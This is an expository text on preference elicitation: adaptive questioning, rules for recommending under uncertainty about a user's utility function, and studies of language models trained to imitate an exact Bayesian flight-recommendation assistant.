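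As with CAPE, prior knowledge explains much of GUIDE's early lead. A version of GUIDE that could only ask investors to compare portfolios, but kept the population data and the step that identifies relevant dimensions, started with a regret of 0.279. Versions without that step started above 0.44. Asking varied questions helped the full system for about five turns, but its recommendations later got worse for two of the investors, and the comparison-only version finished with lower regret.

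### When the best-looking question is a poor choice

Greedy selection can miss a pair of questions that work well together. Suppose there are six equally probable candidates, numbered 1 to 6, and the user never errs. Question X separates 1, 2 and 3 from the rest, Y separates 1 and 2 from the rest, and Z separates 1 and 3 from the rest. A greedy learner asks X first, because X gives 1 bit of information while Y and Z give 0.92 each. Asking either Y or Z next brings the total to 1.46 bits, whereas asking Y and Z without X would have given 1.79.

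Tiwari and colleagues encountered a related problem in GUIDE, where greedy selection could favour types of question whose predicted gains were large but rarely achieved. They adjusted the scores to reflect how well recent questions had worked. They also added an option for GUIDE to look one question further ahead when it compares portfolios.

The calculated gain is reliable only if the assumed utility function and choice rule are accurate. If the learner assumes that the user's errors stay at $10 whatever the stakes, offering $300 against a 50% chance of $1,000 appears to gain 0.98 bits, three times as much as offering $30 against a 50% chance of $100. But if the user's errors grow in proportion to the stakes, the two questions are equally informative. The learner would then choose large stakes for no good reason and be too confident in its conclusions.

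An incorrect utility function may do less harm to the choice of questions. Chapman and colleagues had DOSE choose questions as if utility were exponential, although their simulated users had power utility functions. The rank correlation between estimated and true risk aversion fell only from 0.79 to 0.75. When they reanalysed the same answers with the correct function, the estimates were as accurate as before. Power and exponential functions are fairly similar over the small stakes in these questions, so this is a mild test.

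Users can also gain by misleading an adaptive learner. Suppose a user values the ticket at $34.42, and the learner always offers the midpoint of the remaining range, starting at $50. After four questions, the experimenter picks one at random and pays out the user's choice. This arrangement is worth about $39 to the user if they answer honestly. If they refuse the first $50 instead, the learner offers $75, then $62.50 and $56.25, and accepting all three makes the arrangement worth about $56. The learner's estimate of the ticket's value to this user would then be between $50 and $56.25.

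People seem to manipulate adaptive questions less than they could. Chapman and colleagues describe an experiment by Ray and colleagues in which participants answered ten adaptive questions. Someone who cared only about average payoffs and foresaw every question could have earned just 8% more than someone who took the best option each time. Telling participants that they could manipulate the questions did not raise their average earnings, and most of them said they had not tried.

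When the stakes are higher, Chapman and colleagues suggest picking the question that counts for payment from the full set of possible questions, whether or not the user has seen it. If the question is new, the user answers it then. Earlier answers no longer affect which offers the user may be paid for, so the user gains nothing by misleading the learner. But each answer is also less likely to count, so the user has less reason to think carefully about it.

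## How should an assistant act while the parameters are still uncertain?

A learner usually has to recommend something before it knows the user's parameters. If one option is best under every remaining candidate set of parameter values, the learner can recommend it without finding out which candidate is right. If the best option depends on which candidate is right, the learner needs a rule for weighing the candidates against each other.

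### Averaging expected utility over the candidates

The usual rule calculates an option's expected utility under each candidate and averages the results, using the posterior probabilities as weights:

EEU(d) = Σ P(θ) Σ P(x | d) u(x; θ).

The inner sum runs over the outcomes x of option d, and the outer sum runs over the candidates. *On the Foundations of Expected Expected Utility* (Boutilier, 2003) studies when this double average leads to sensible decisions.

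Suppose the user's exponent is 0.5 with probability 0.9 and 1 with probability 0.1. The learner has to choose for the user between a sure $30 and the ticket with a 50% chance of $100.

| Scale | Sure $30 | Ticket | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| x^a, with x in dollars | 7.9 | 9.5 | ticket |
| each function rescaled so that u($100) = 1 | 0.52 | 0.50 | sure sum |

Both rows have the same candidates, probabilities and predicted choices, but the recommendations differ. With x^a in dollars, the sure sum is better by only 0.48 if the exponent is 0.5, while the ticket is better by 20 if the exponent is 1, so the less probable exponent determines the recommendation. Rescaling divides the first difference by 10 and the second by 100, which has the same effect on the decision as making an exponent of 1 ten times less probable relative to 0.5.

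Counting money in hundreds of dollars produces the second row without any deliberate rescaling, and any unit above about $22 favours the sure sum. Boutilier warns of this sensitivity to how the utility function is written. More observations can't remove it, because rescaling a candidate leaves its predicted choices unchanged. Adding a constant to a candidate doesn't affect the recommendation, because it changes every option's average by the same amount.

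The same problem arises in averaging over people. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022), in *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation*, discuss researchers who rank text-writing programs by their average human ratings. Their example is one person who scores between 0 and 10 and another who scores between 90 and 100. If both rated the same programs, they would influence the ranking equally, because each uses a span of ten points. But someone whose scores spanned 100 points would have ten times as much influence as either of them.

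### A shared best and worst outcome

Boutilier's solution, as Ethayarajh and Jurafsky describe it, requires all the candidate utility functions to have the same best and worst outcomes and to assign the same values to them. If those values are 1 and 0, utility has a meaning that doesn't depend on the formula. The utility of $30 is then the probability p at which the user would be indifferent between receiving $30 and taking a gamble that gives the best outcome with probability p and the worst outcome otherwise.

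If the best outcome is $100 and the worst is nothing, $30 is worth a 55% chance of $100 under an exponent of 0.5 and a 30% chance under an exponent of 1. The average, weighted by the learner's beliefs about the exponent, is 52%. The ticket is a 50% chance of $100 under both exponents, so the learner recommends the sure $30. It is now averaging probabilities of the same prize, which is much easier to defend than averaging the square root of a sum of money with the sum itself.

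However, the learner still has to decide which outcomes to include. Suppose the probability of an exponent of 0.5 is 0.7 instead of 0.9. With $100 as the best outcome, the average utility is 0.47 for the sure sum and 0.50 for the ticket, so the learner chooses the ticket. If the best outcome is $1,000, although neither option can pay that much, the averages become 0.130 for the sure sum and 0.126 for the ticket, so the learner chooses the sure sum. Chen and Liu set the utility of the largest outcome the user cares about to 1, and the modeller picks that outcome in advance. This choice is harmless when estimating the utility function, but it can change the decision when the learner averages over candidates.

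The candidates may also disagree about which outcomes are best and worst. They agree about money, because more money is better under every power function with a positive exponent. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky think people could agree on a correct and an incorrect translation, but not on the best possible story.

### Averaging certainty equivalents

A learner can avoid the problem of scale by converting each option into money before averaging, because rescaling a utility function doesn't change these amounts. The ticket's certainty equivalent is $25 under an exponent of 0.5 and $50 under an exponent of 1. Its probability-weighted average is $27.50, so the learner recommends the sure $30. Gao and colleagues also judged their subjects' insurance decisions in money terms.

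This rule can give inconsistent recommendations, though. Suppose the user has a 20% chance of receiving whichever option the learner picks and otherwise gets nothing. The choice is now between a 20% chance of $30 and a 10% chance of $100. Under each candidate the user's preference is the same as before, as the independence condition of expected utility theory requires. But the average certainty equivalents are $1.68 and $1.90, so the learner switches to the option with the $100 prize. Averaging utilities on a shared scale avoids this problem, because the 20% chance multiplies both averages by 0.2.

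Averaging in dollars also assumes that a dollar lost matters equally under every candidate. That may be reasonable for small sums, but the user's choices provide no evidence for it.

### Minimax regret

Minimax regret does without probabilities. In Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues (2006), *Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision Criterion*, an option's maximum regret is the most utility the user could lose by getting it instead of their best option, under any utility function that is still possible:

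MR(d) = max over θ and d′ of [U(d′; θ) − U(d; θ)].

The learner recommends the option with the smallest maximum regret. On a scale where u($100) = 1, the maximum regret is 0.20 for the sure $30, reached if the exponent is 1, and 0.05 for the ticket, reached if the exponent is 0.5. The learner therefore recommends the ticket, even though it assigns a 90% probability to the user preferring the $30.

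Boutilier and colleagues defend the rule on practical grounds. A sensible prior over utility functions is hard to construct, while bounds on the parameters are easier to obtain and calculate with. Maximum regret also limits the expected loss under any prior. They report that procurement clients wanted such a guarantee because they might still "leave money on the table" even if the average result was good. These arguments are strongest when the prior is a guess. If the 90% came from many consistent choices, ignoring it would waste evidence.

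Minimax regret also depends on how utility is scaled. If the learner sets the utility of $10,000 to 1, the maximum regret is 0.0020 for the sure sum and 0.0048 for the ticket, so the recommendation switches to the sure sum. In *Incremental Utility Elicitation with the Minimax Regret Decision Criterion*, Wang and Boutilier apply the rule to gambles whose utilities all lie between 0 and 1, and they assume a known best and worst outcome in their questions.

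Another objection is that adding an option can change the choice between two others, as Boutilier and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose a user's utility for a flat is a weighted sum of its scores for size and commute, and the weight on size is either 0.8 or 0.2.

| Flat | Size | Commute | Utility, weight 0.8 | Utility, weight 0.2 | Maximum regret, A and B only | Maximum regret, all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
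| A | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.08 | 0.42 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.13 | 0.34 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.80 | – | 0.42 |

The learner recommends A when only A and B are available. When C comes on the market, it recommends B, although nothing about A, B or the user has changed.

### When the upper bound of utility is unknown

Under exponential utility, c determines how close the utility of a given sum comes to the upper bound. Suppose c is equally likely to be $100 or $1,000, and the learner must choose between a sure $100 and a 30% chance of $1,000. The user prefers the sure sum if c is $100 and the gamble if c is $1,000. The learner can scale the two candidate utility functions to have the same upper bound or the same utility for $100, but not both.

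| Rule | Sure $100 | 30% chance of $1,000 | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average utility, upper bound = 1 | 0.36 | 0.24 | sure sum |
| Average utility, u($100) = 1 | 1.00 | 1.23 | gamble |
| Average certainty equivalent | $100 | $123 | gamble |
| Maximum regret, upper bound = 1 | 0.09 | 0.33 | sure sum |
| Maximum regret, u($100) = 1 | 0.99 | 0.53 | gamble |

Giving every candidate the same upper bound treats that bound as the shared best outcome, even though no sum of money reaches it. Setting the utility of $100 to 1 instead makes the upper bound about 1.6 if c is $100 and about 10.5 if c is $1,000, so the candidate with c = $1,000 has more influence over decisions about large prizes.

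The effect is extreme if one of the candidate utility functions has no upper bound. Suppose the learner is 99% certain that the user's utility is exponential with c = $100, and gives 1% to a power function with an exponent of 1. It must choose between a sure $100 and a one-in-a-million chance of $100 billion. An exponential user would value the gamble at about a hundredth of a cent, and a user with the power function would value it at $100,000. If both functions are scaled so that u($100) = 1, the gamble's average utility is about 10, compared with 1 for the sure sum. Its average certainty equivalent is about $1,000, and minimax regret also selects the gamble. All three rules would therefore have the user give up $100 for a gamble that, with 99% probability, the user values at almost nothing.

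Making $100 billion the shared best outcome reverses the recommendation under both average utility and minimax regret. But on that scale, the unbounded candidate barely affects choices between everyday sums, even if it is quite probable.

A shared scale that covers every outcome on offer seems the best default, because it gives utility a clear meaning and respects the independence condition. A learner should still check whether its recommendation changes under a different choice of best outcome. If it does, the decision depends on a judgment about how to compare candidates, which no further choices by the user can settle.

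### Acting on the average parameters

It would be convenient to replace the whole posterior with the average value of each parameter. For the weights in a weighted sum, this is exact once the scale is fixed:

E[w₁u₁(x₁) + … + wₙuₙ(xₙ)] = E[w₁]u₁(x₁) + … + E[wₙ]uₙ(xₙ).

In the example with flats, if the two weights on size are equally probable, the average weight is 0.5. This gives flat A a utility of 0.50, which equals the average of its utilities under the two weights, 0.62 and 0.38. This equality holds for any posterior, however wide or skewed, even if the weights are strongly correlated.

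The scale of the weights still matters, because it can change their average across candidates. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) uses two scales, one in which the weights add up to 1 and one in which their squares do. Both describe any single user equally well. But suppose there are two equally probable candidates, one that puts all the weight on the first of two attributes and one that weights them equally. The average weight on the first attribute is 3 times the weight on the second under the first scale, and about 2.4 times under the second scale. Giving up 0.1 on the first attribute to gain 0.27 on the second would therefore be a mistake under the first scale and an improvement under the second.

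A single set of weights is useful because a program can then search directly for the best policy. Zilberstein and colleagues asked each participant roughly 40 questions about the results they wanted from a system for allocating donor hearts, such as fewer deaths on the waiting list. They combined the answers into one weighted sum and optimised an allocation policy for it. Measured by that sum, the current US policy achieved 66% of what would have been possible with hindsight, compared with 95% for the optimised policy.

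Acting on the average is not exact when the parameter is an exponent. Suppose the exponent a is 0.25 or 1 with equal probability, and u($100) = 1. Under the average exponent of 0.625, a sure $30 has a utility of 0.47, so the learner would recommend the ticket. But the utility of $30 is 0.74 under an exponent of 0.25 and 0.30 under an exponent of 1, which averages 0.52, so a learner using the full posterior would recommend the $30. The two results differ because utility is a curved function of the exponent.

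No other single exponent would solve the problem, because matching the average utility of $30 takes an exponent of 0.54, while matching the average utility of $5 takes 0.45.

The learner can instead average the utility of each outcome. *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation* (Chajewska, Koller and Parr, 2000) sets the utility of the best outcome to 1 and the worst to 0, and replaces the utility of every other outcome with its average under the posterior. Expected utility is a weighted sum of outcome utilities, so these averages give the exact expected utility of any gamble under the posterior, and a standard planning method can use them as if they were the user's known utilities. For money, the learner stores one average utility curve. It still needs the full posterior to update its beliefs and to decide whether to ask another question.

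### When another question is worth asking

The value of information is how much the learner expects an answer to improve its decision:

V = Σ P(r) max EEU(d | r) − max EEU(d).

Here r is a possible answer, and each maximum is over the available options. Unlike information gain, V is positive only if some answer would change the recommendation. Even then, the question is worth asking only if V outweighs the user's time and effort.

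Sometimes even wide uncertainty doesn't affect the decision. Suppose the learner knows only that the exponent is between 0.1 and 1, so the ticket could be worth anything from ten cents to $50. If the alternative is a sure $60, the user should take it under every exponent in that range, whatever the choice of scale. Questions about the exponent could yield plenty of information but would have no value for this decision.

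For the original choice between a sure $30 and the ticket, the exponent does matter. With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and u($100) = 1, the learner currently recommends the sure $30, which has an expected utility of 0.523. If it knew the exponent, it would recommend the ticket in the 10% case and gain 0.2. Perfect information is therefore worth 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, equivalent to adding two percentage points to the chance of winning $100. This is also the expected loss from asking no more questions. Chajewska and colleagues stop asking when the expected loss falls below a threshold set in advance.

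A user's answer is less valuable than perfect information because users make errors. Suppose the learner asks whether the user would prefer a sure $40 or the ticket, and the user errs on a scale of $10. If the user picks the ticket, the probability that the exponent is 1 rises from 10% to 31%. The two options tie when that probability is about 19%, so the learner would switch its recommendation. The question has a value of 0.007, about a third of the value of perfect information.

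Asking about a sure $20 instead has no value by itself, because neither answer would change the recommendation. If the user prefers the ticket, the probability of an exponent of 1 rises only to 15%, and if the user prefers the $20, it falls. But if the learner asked the question twice and the user picked the ticket both times, the probability would reach 21%, enough to change the recommendation. The pair of questions therefore has a small positive value. *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* treats questioning as a sequence of decisions for this reason.

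Suppose a learner looks only one question ahead and asks whether an outcome's utility is above or below some value. Chajewska and colleagues prove that the most valuable such question uses a value at which two strategies tie, at least when the learner's beliefs about different outcomes are independent. The learner therefore has only a finite number of questions to compare. In the example, the options tie when $30 has a utility of 0.5, so the best question about $30 is whether the user prefers it to a 50% chance of $100, which is the decision itself. In medicine, the strategies are whole plans of tests and treatments, so asking about single outcomes is easier than asking the user to compare plans.

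A learner that uses minimax regret can choose questions in a similar way. Wang and Boutilier first considered picking the question whose less helpful answer reduces maximum regret the most. This method can stall because every question may have one answer that doesn't help. Weighting the improvement from each answer by that answer's probability worked considerably better in their tests.

Boutilier and colleagues compared two ways of asking about the parameters of a utility function. The first is to always halve the widest remaining range, which reduces uncertainty evenly and has the best theoretical guarantee. The second is to ask only about parameters that affect the regret of the current recommendation. The second worked much better in practice because it avoided questions about preferences that didn't affect the decision.

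## How well do language models infer a user's parameters?

A large language model is a program trained to predict text. When it acts as an assistant, it usually has no list of candidates, no prior and no choice rule. It receives the user's past choices as text and produces a recommendation as text. In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2026) measured how close such recommendations come to those of an exact Bayesian learner. They used a flight-booking task small enough for that learner to list every candidate.

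### The flight task and its exact assistant

Each flight has a departure time, a duration, a number of stops and a price, all rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A simulated user's utility is a weighted sum of these four numbers. Each weight is −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1, and a negative weight means that the user prefers low values, such as a low price. This gives 5⁴ = 625 combinations, or 624 candidates without the user who is indifferent to everything. Doubling all of a user's weights does not change the user's choices, so the candidates include 80 pairs that cannot be distinguished by their choices.

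In each of five rounds, the assistant recommends one of three flights and then learns which one the user prefers. The user always picks the flight with the highest utility, with ties broken at random. After each round, Qiu and colleagues tested the assistant on 100 new sets of three flights without giving it any feedback. Random guessing would be right 33% of the time.

The exact assistant starts with equal probabilities for all 624 candidates. The likelihood is 1 if a candidate predicts the observed choice and 0 otherwise, so each choice rules out some candidates and leaves the others equally probable. Suppose two of the three flights differ only in price and the user picks the cheaper one. This rules out the 250 candidates with a positive weight on price. The comparison with the third flight may also rule out some of the 250 with a negative weight and some of the 124 with a weight of zero.

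The assistant averages each weight over the posterior and recommends the best flight under those averages. Because utility is a weighted sum, this flight also has the highest average utility over the posterior. Its recommendation was right 58% of the time after one round and 81% after five.

A system designed only to match the user's choices could slightly outperform the assistant, whose performance Qiu and colleagues describe as the best that any system could achieve. Suppose flight A is better by 0.1 under candidates with a total probability of 60%, and flight B is better by 0.5 under the rest. The assistant recommends B because it has the higher average utility, although the user will probably choose A.

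### Untuned models and people

The table shows the accuracy of eight language models without special training, and of people who took the assistant's role. The number before "B" in a model's name is its size, in billions of internal numbers.

| Assistant | After one round | After five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 37% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 37% | 40% |
| Llama 3 8B | 36% | 38% |
| Llama 3 70B | 45% | 58% |
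| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% | 37% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 42% | 49% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 40% | 42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 51% |
| Human participants | 39% | 47% |
| Exact assistant | 58% | 81% |

Only Llama 3 70B improved more than the human participants did, and after five rounds it was only as accurate as the exact assistant was after one. Each of the 720 participants advised one of 48 simulated users. When several preferences fitted the evidence, the participants tended to fall back on a simple rule, such as recommending the cheapest flight. *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* (van Steenkiste and Linzen, 2026) reports that untuned language models often do this too.

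Qiu and colleagues asked Gemma 2 9B to reason step by step, described the flights with numbers instead of words, and extended the interaction to 30 rounds. The model's accuracy stayed between 36% and 39% across these changes.

Gemma's accuracy was low partly because it didn't use what it had inferred. When the researchers asked it to rate the user's preferences on a five-point scale and had an ordinary program choose flights from those ratings, accuracy rose from 37% to 48%. When they gave Gemma the exact assistant's posterior in words, its recommendations were right only 38% of the time.

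*BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap in a task with film ratings. Seven models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families had to work out which of four types a user belonged to and then predict the user's rating of another film. Larger models were better at identifying the type, but this did not reliably make their predictions more accurate.

### Training on guesses and training on answers

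Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on chosen examples. Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned three of the smaller models on 6,240 five-round conversations, ten for each simulated user. In one version of the conversations, the assistant always recommended the flight that the user preferred. In the other, it gave the same recommendations as the exact assistant, which were often wrong in the early rounds.

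They then tested the models on new flights and on two tasks that the training had not covered. The hotel task has the same structure as the flight task, with distance, price, rating and amenities as its four features. The shopping task uses descriptions of real products in 100 categories, and its users want things such as a machine-washable shirt in a particular size. The table gives accuracy after five rounds. For flights and hotels, the last column shows the exact assistant's accuracy. Shopping has no exact assistant, so the column instead shows the accuracy of the same model fine-tuned directly on shopping data.

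| Task and model | Untuned | Tuned on correct answers | Tuned on the exact assistant's guesses | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flights, Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 61% | 76% | 81% |
| Flights, Llama 3 8B | 38% | 62% | 75% | 81% |
| Flights, Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% | 53% | 68% | 81% |
| Hotels, Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 53% | 66% | 81% |
| Hotels, Llama 3 8B | 41% | 56% | 65% | 81% |
| Hotels, Qwen 2.5 7B | 36% | 48% | 59% | 81% |
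| Shopping, Gemma 2 9B | 54% | 61% | 73% | 84% |
| Shopping, Llama 3 8B | 59% | 63% | 70% | 82% |
| Shopping, Qwen 2.5 7B | 43% | 66% | 69% | 81% |

Training on the exact assistant's guesses, which were sometimes wrong, worked better than training on the right answers in every row. For Qwen on shopping, the difference was not statistically significant. A likely reason for the advantage is that a model cannot predict the right answer from the early rounds of a conversation, so training on it rewards patterns that aren't there. The exact assistant's guess always follows from the choices made so far.

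Errors alone don't explain the advantage. When Qiu and colleagues trained Gemma on correct answers with 40% replaced by random wrong ones, it reached only 45% on flights. The exact assistant's prior mattered less. Gemma reached 71% when trained on examples from an assistant that started with Gemma's own initial beliefs about users, and 66% when the assistant started with the opposite beliefs.

The tuned models also worked with flights that had two to eight features, although all of their training examples had four. They remained well ahead of the untuned models, and their accuracy relative to the exact assistant fell only moderately as features were added. With eight features, the same five weights give 5⁸ − 1 = 390,624 candidates. Qiu and colleagues tested a random sample of up to 1,000 users for each number of features, which left out some possible users when there were five or more features.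 Their description doesn't make clear whether the exact assistant also considered only the sampled users. If it did, it had a much easier problem than a learner who must consider all 390,624.

A full list of that length would still have been practical. At the 100 million updates a second assumed earlier for enumeration, processing one choice takes about 0.004 seconds. Running a language model for every user and test question is far slower. The results with eight features therefore show that the trained skill carries over to larger problems, but not that a language model can solve a problem too large to enumerate.

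### Real users

The simulated users never made mistakes, and those who liked high prices were as common as those who liked low ones. To test the models with real people, Qiu and colleagues asked 500 participants to rate their own preferences for the four features and then choose a flight from each of five sets. They told participants to follow their stated preferences, but the choices matched those preferences only 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice.

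The exact assistant and the tuned models were less accurate with these participants than with simulated users, but they still improved from round to round. The models tuned on the exact assistant's guesses were more accurate than the exact assistant. Untuned models did well from the start but did not improve. Most people want cheaper flights, so an assistant can often be right without learning anything about the individual.

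The exact assistant did badly here because its likelihood allows no errors, so a single mistake permanently rules out the true candidate. The true candidate has a 59% chance of remaining after five rounds if the user errs on 10% of choices, and about an 8% chance if the user errs on 40%. Once it is ruled out, any candidates left are those that happen to fit the mistakes, and there may be none.

A likelihood that allows for errors, such as the logit rule, would solve much of this problem. The exact assistant also used a uniform prior, although data from earlier users would have shown that most people prefer low prices. So the tuned models beat an exact calculation based on two unrealistic assumptions, which is weaker evidence for them than beating a well-specified list would be.

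In simulations where users made random errors, tuned Gemma was more accurate than the exact assistant when users chose wrongly 10% to 60% of the time. This is probably because a language model's recommendation depends on the whole conversation, and no single choice rules anything out completely.

The 60% figure may also overstate how often people made mistakes. A person might have a maximum price, or dislike late flights only when they are long, and neither preference fits a weighted sum. Someone might also care more about price than the five-point scale could express. These people would appear inconsistent even if they always picked the flight they liked best.

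### Does the tuned model hold beliefs and use them?

A model could imitate the exact assistant's recommendations without representing anything like a posterior. *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) examines the internals of the same tuned models to check for such a representation. Two of its researchers also worked on the earlier study. Its main results are for Gemma 2 9B.

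In the fifth round, the version tuned on guesses made the same recommendation as the exact assistant 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the version tuned on correct answers. The untuned model agreed at a rate close to chance. When the version tuned on guesses disagreed with the exact assistant, its errors were also closer to the assistant's ranking. It gave an average probability of 52% to the assistant's second choice and 17% to its last, compared with 48% and 26% for the version tuned on correct answers.

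The next test used linear probes. A language model computes a long list of numbers for each word at each of its layers, and a linear probe is a simple formula fitted afterwards to predict some quantity from those numbers. Here the quantity was the probability that the exact assistant assigned to each possible weight before it saw the user's fifth choice. Tsvilodub and colleagues measured the probe's error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for a perfect match. Assigning equal probability to every weight gives a divergence of 0.62–0.77, depending on the feature. At the best layers, the probe's divergence averaged 0.25 for the model tuned on guesses and 0.40 for the model tuned on correct answers. Almost none of this information could be recovered from the untuned model with the probe.

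A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the model might not use it. So Tsvilodub and colleagues changed the model's internal numbers. They averaged the numbers from 500 conversations in which the exact assistant was most confident about one preference, such as a liking for long flights. They then mixed this average into the model's processing of other conversations. If the model uses the information, its recommendation should change in the cases where the exact assistant's would, and stay the same in the others. They averaged the success rates for these two kinds of case, so a model that never changed its recommendation would score 0.5.

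The version tuned on guesses scored 0.77, and mixing in a random pattern had almost no effect. The version tuned on correct answers scored barely above 0.5. Its score rose to 0.61 when the researchers gave it the other version's belief pattern, so better beliefs helped, but it made less use of them than the version tuned on guesses did.

Another test applied the exact assistant's decision rule to the beliefs found by the probe. For the version tuned on guesses, agreement with the exact assistant rose only from 0.84 to 0.86, which suggests that its remaining errors come mostly from inaccurate beliefs and not from failing to act on them. For the version tuned on correct answers, agreement rose from 0.69 to 0.78, so that model contained information it didn't use.

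The tuned model probably gathers evidence from the whole conversation each time it makes a recommendation, rather than updating its beliefs one round at a time as the exact assistant does. When the researchers blocked the flow of information so that each recommendation could draw only on the most recent feedback, agreement fell from 0.84 to 0.56. It fell less, to 0.68, when the final recommendation could draw directly on all the earlier rounds. However, neither restriction matched the model's normal processing well.

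These conclusions don't hold equally for all three models. Changing the beliefs had a smaller effect in Llama 3.1 8B and almost none in Qwen 2.5 7B, even though the tuned Qwen model also agreed with the exact assistant more often than the version tuned on correct answers. Similarly, Qiu and colleagues had found that Qwen's recommendations after tuning were right 68% of the time, but recommendations calculated from the user preferences it stated were right only 36% of the time. Good recommendations therefore don't show that a model's account of the user is reliable.

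Tsvilodub and colleagues also measured how much users' random choices lowered the exact assistant's accuracy. In the fifth round, it was 81% with error-free users, 68% when one of the user's choices was random, and 42% when three were.

### Results for newer models

The models in these studies all date from 2024, except GPT-4.1 Mini, which came out in 2025. Their low scores are weak evidence of what the best current models can do.

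In *Hypotheses-Guided Self Distillation for Continual Personalization*, Hwang, Mitra and colleagues (2026) tested three newer small models, Gemma4-4B, Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-9B, on the flight data. Without tuning, the models were 40–42% accurate, hardly better than the older small models, even though they were given up to 25 of a user's choices.

Hwang and colleagues fine-tuned these models without an exact assistant. The model writes short statements about what the user seems to prefer, rates its confidence in each from 1 to 5, and revises them as choices accumulate. During training, a copy of the model that is also given the user's next message provides the target for each response. Accuracy rose to 62% for Gemma4-4B, 74% for Qwen3.5-4B and 76% for Qwen3.5-9B. The same training without the written statements reached 62%, 74% and 74%, so most of the gain came from the training procedure.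 The exact assistant's 81% is not directly comparable, because it had seen only five choices.

Hwang and colleagues tested no model larger than 9 billion parameters. *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested larger and newer models on a different task. The models saw a set of past cases and estimated the probability of an outcome in a new case. Separately, they chose an action, given the penalty for each kind of mistake. When cases had at most one feature, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 made no serious errors if they could reason before answering. With five features, errors appeared, mainly because the estimated probabilities were wrong. GPT-5.5 made large errors even on the simple cases when it had to answer without reasoning.

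These models, which are no longer the newest, would probably do much better on the flight task than the untuned models of 2024. But Sun and colleagues' task involves no hidden preferences, so we can't use it to estimate how much better.

### What imitation gains and loses

A trained imitator is most useful when the possible sets of weights can't be listed. This is true of the shopping task, yet training on simulated flights raised accuracy there by 11 to 26 percentage points. The imitator can also read ordinary descriptions and use general knowledge of what people tend to want. The computation it needs for each recommendation depends on the length of the conversation, not on the number of candidate sets of weights.

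Where a list of candidates is feasible, the imitator is less accurate with consistent users, by 5 to 13 points on flights, and much harder to adjust. A learner with a list can change the prior or allow for errors by editing one formula and recalculating, while an imitator may need new examples and more training. The list also provides a probability for every candidate, which the learner needs to choose informative questions or calculate how much worse off a recommendation might leave the user. An imitator's stated beliefs may be too inaccurate for this, as Qwen's were.

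The two approaches can also be combined. When an ordinary program chose flights using the preferences a model stated, accuracy rose from 42% to 50% for GPT-4.1 Mini and from 51% to 57% for Gemini 1.5 Pro, without any tuning. Qiu and colleagues also trained Gemma 2 9B on both the exact assistant's recommendations and its estimates of the user's weights. Gemma's own recommendations were then right 78% of the time, and recommendations calculated from its stated beliefs were right 79% of the time, close to the exact assistant's 81%.

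## What happens when the assumed form is wrong?

The learner depends on the formula it starts with, whether it uses a full list of candidates, a faster approximation or a language model trained to imitate the list. If the user's utility function is outside the assumed family, the posterior from Bayes' rule still narrows as choices accumulate. It settles on the candidate whose predictions are closest to the user's behaviour in Kullback–Leibler divergence. The same thing happens when the true parameter value lies between two grid points, but a finer grid solves that problem and can't help when no parameter value is right.

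### Certain and wrong

The divergence is an average over the questions the learner asked, so the learner's conclusion can depend on which questions those were. Suppose a user has exponential utility with c = $100 and errs on a scale of $10, but the learner assumes power utility. The learner asks many questions about one or both of two gambles, each time offering a sure sum close to the gamble's value to the user.

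| Gambles in the questions | Exponent the learner settles on | Predicted value, 50% chance of $100 | Predicted value, 50% chance of $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% chance of $100 | 0.72 | $38 | $380 |
| 50% chance of $1,000 | 0.26 | $7 | $69 |
| both, equally often | 0.26 | $7 | $71 |
| *the user's actual values* | – | $38 | $69 |

When the user is asked about both gambles, the answers about the larger one almost entirely determine the exponent, because an error of $10 is small compared with that gamble.

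More data makes the learner more confident without making it more accurate. Suppose the user values the larger gamble at $69. After 400 questions about the smaller gamble, the posterior standard deviation of the smaller gamble's value is about $1, so the learner estimates the larger gamble's value at $380, give or take $10. After 1,600 questions, the estimate would still be $380, with the margin reduced to $5.

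### A user who has enough at $80

In that example, the learner could have noticed the problem by asking about both gambles. Sometimes, though, the answers so far give no sign that the assumed form is wrong. Suppose a user's utility is min(x, 80), so money above $80 adds nothing, and every question so far has had stakes of $80 or less. In that range, the user's utility is a straight line, identical to a power function with an exponent of 1.

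Suppose the learner considers exponents of 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and asks the user a hundred times to choose between a sure $35 and a 50% chance of $80. The user values the gamble at $40 and makes errors on a scale of $10. The answers typically favour an exponent of 1 over 0.75 by about 4,000 to 1, and over the other two by far more.

The learner now has to predict whether the user would prefer a sure $45 or a 50% chance of $1,000. With an exponent of 1, the gamble is worth $500, so the learner puts the probability that the user takes the $45 at less than one in a billion billion. But $1,000 has a utility of only 80 to this user, so the gamble has a utility of 40, and the user takes the $45.

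If the learner simply updates on this choice, the odds swing to about 7 to 1 in favour of an exponent of 0.75, and it does not detect satiation. It then undervalues the small gamble, at about $32, and still values the large one at almost $400.

### One curve for small and large stakes

The learner's choice of zero point is also part of the assumed form. Classical expected utility theory applies utility to a person's total wealth, so the same curve has to describe how the person chooses both when betting with a colleague and when buying a house. Rabin (2000), in *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory*, proved a theorem that assumes only that utility is increasing and concave, and that makes it very hard to believe one curve can do both.

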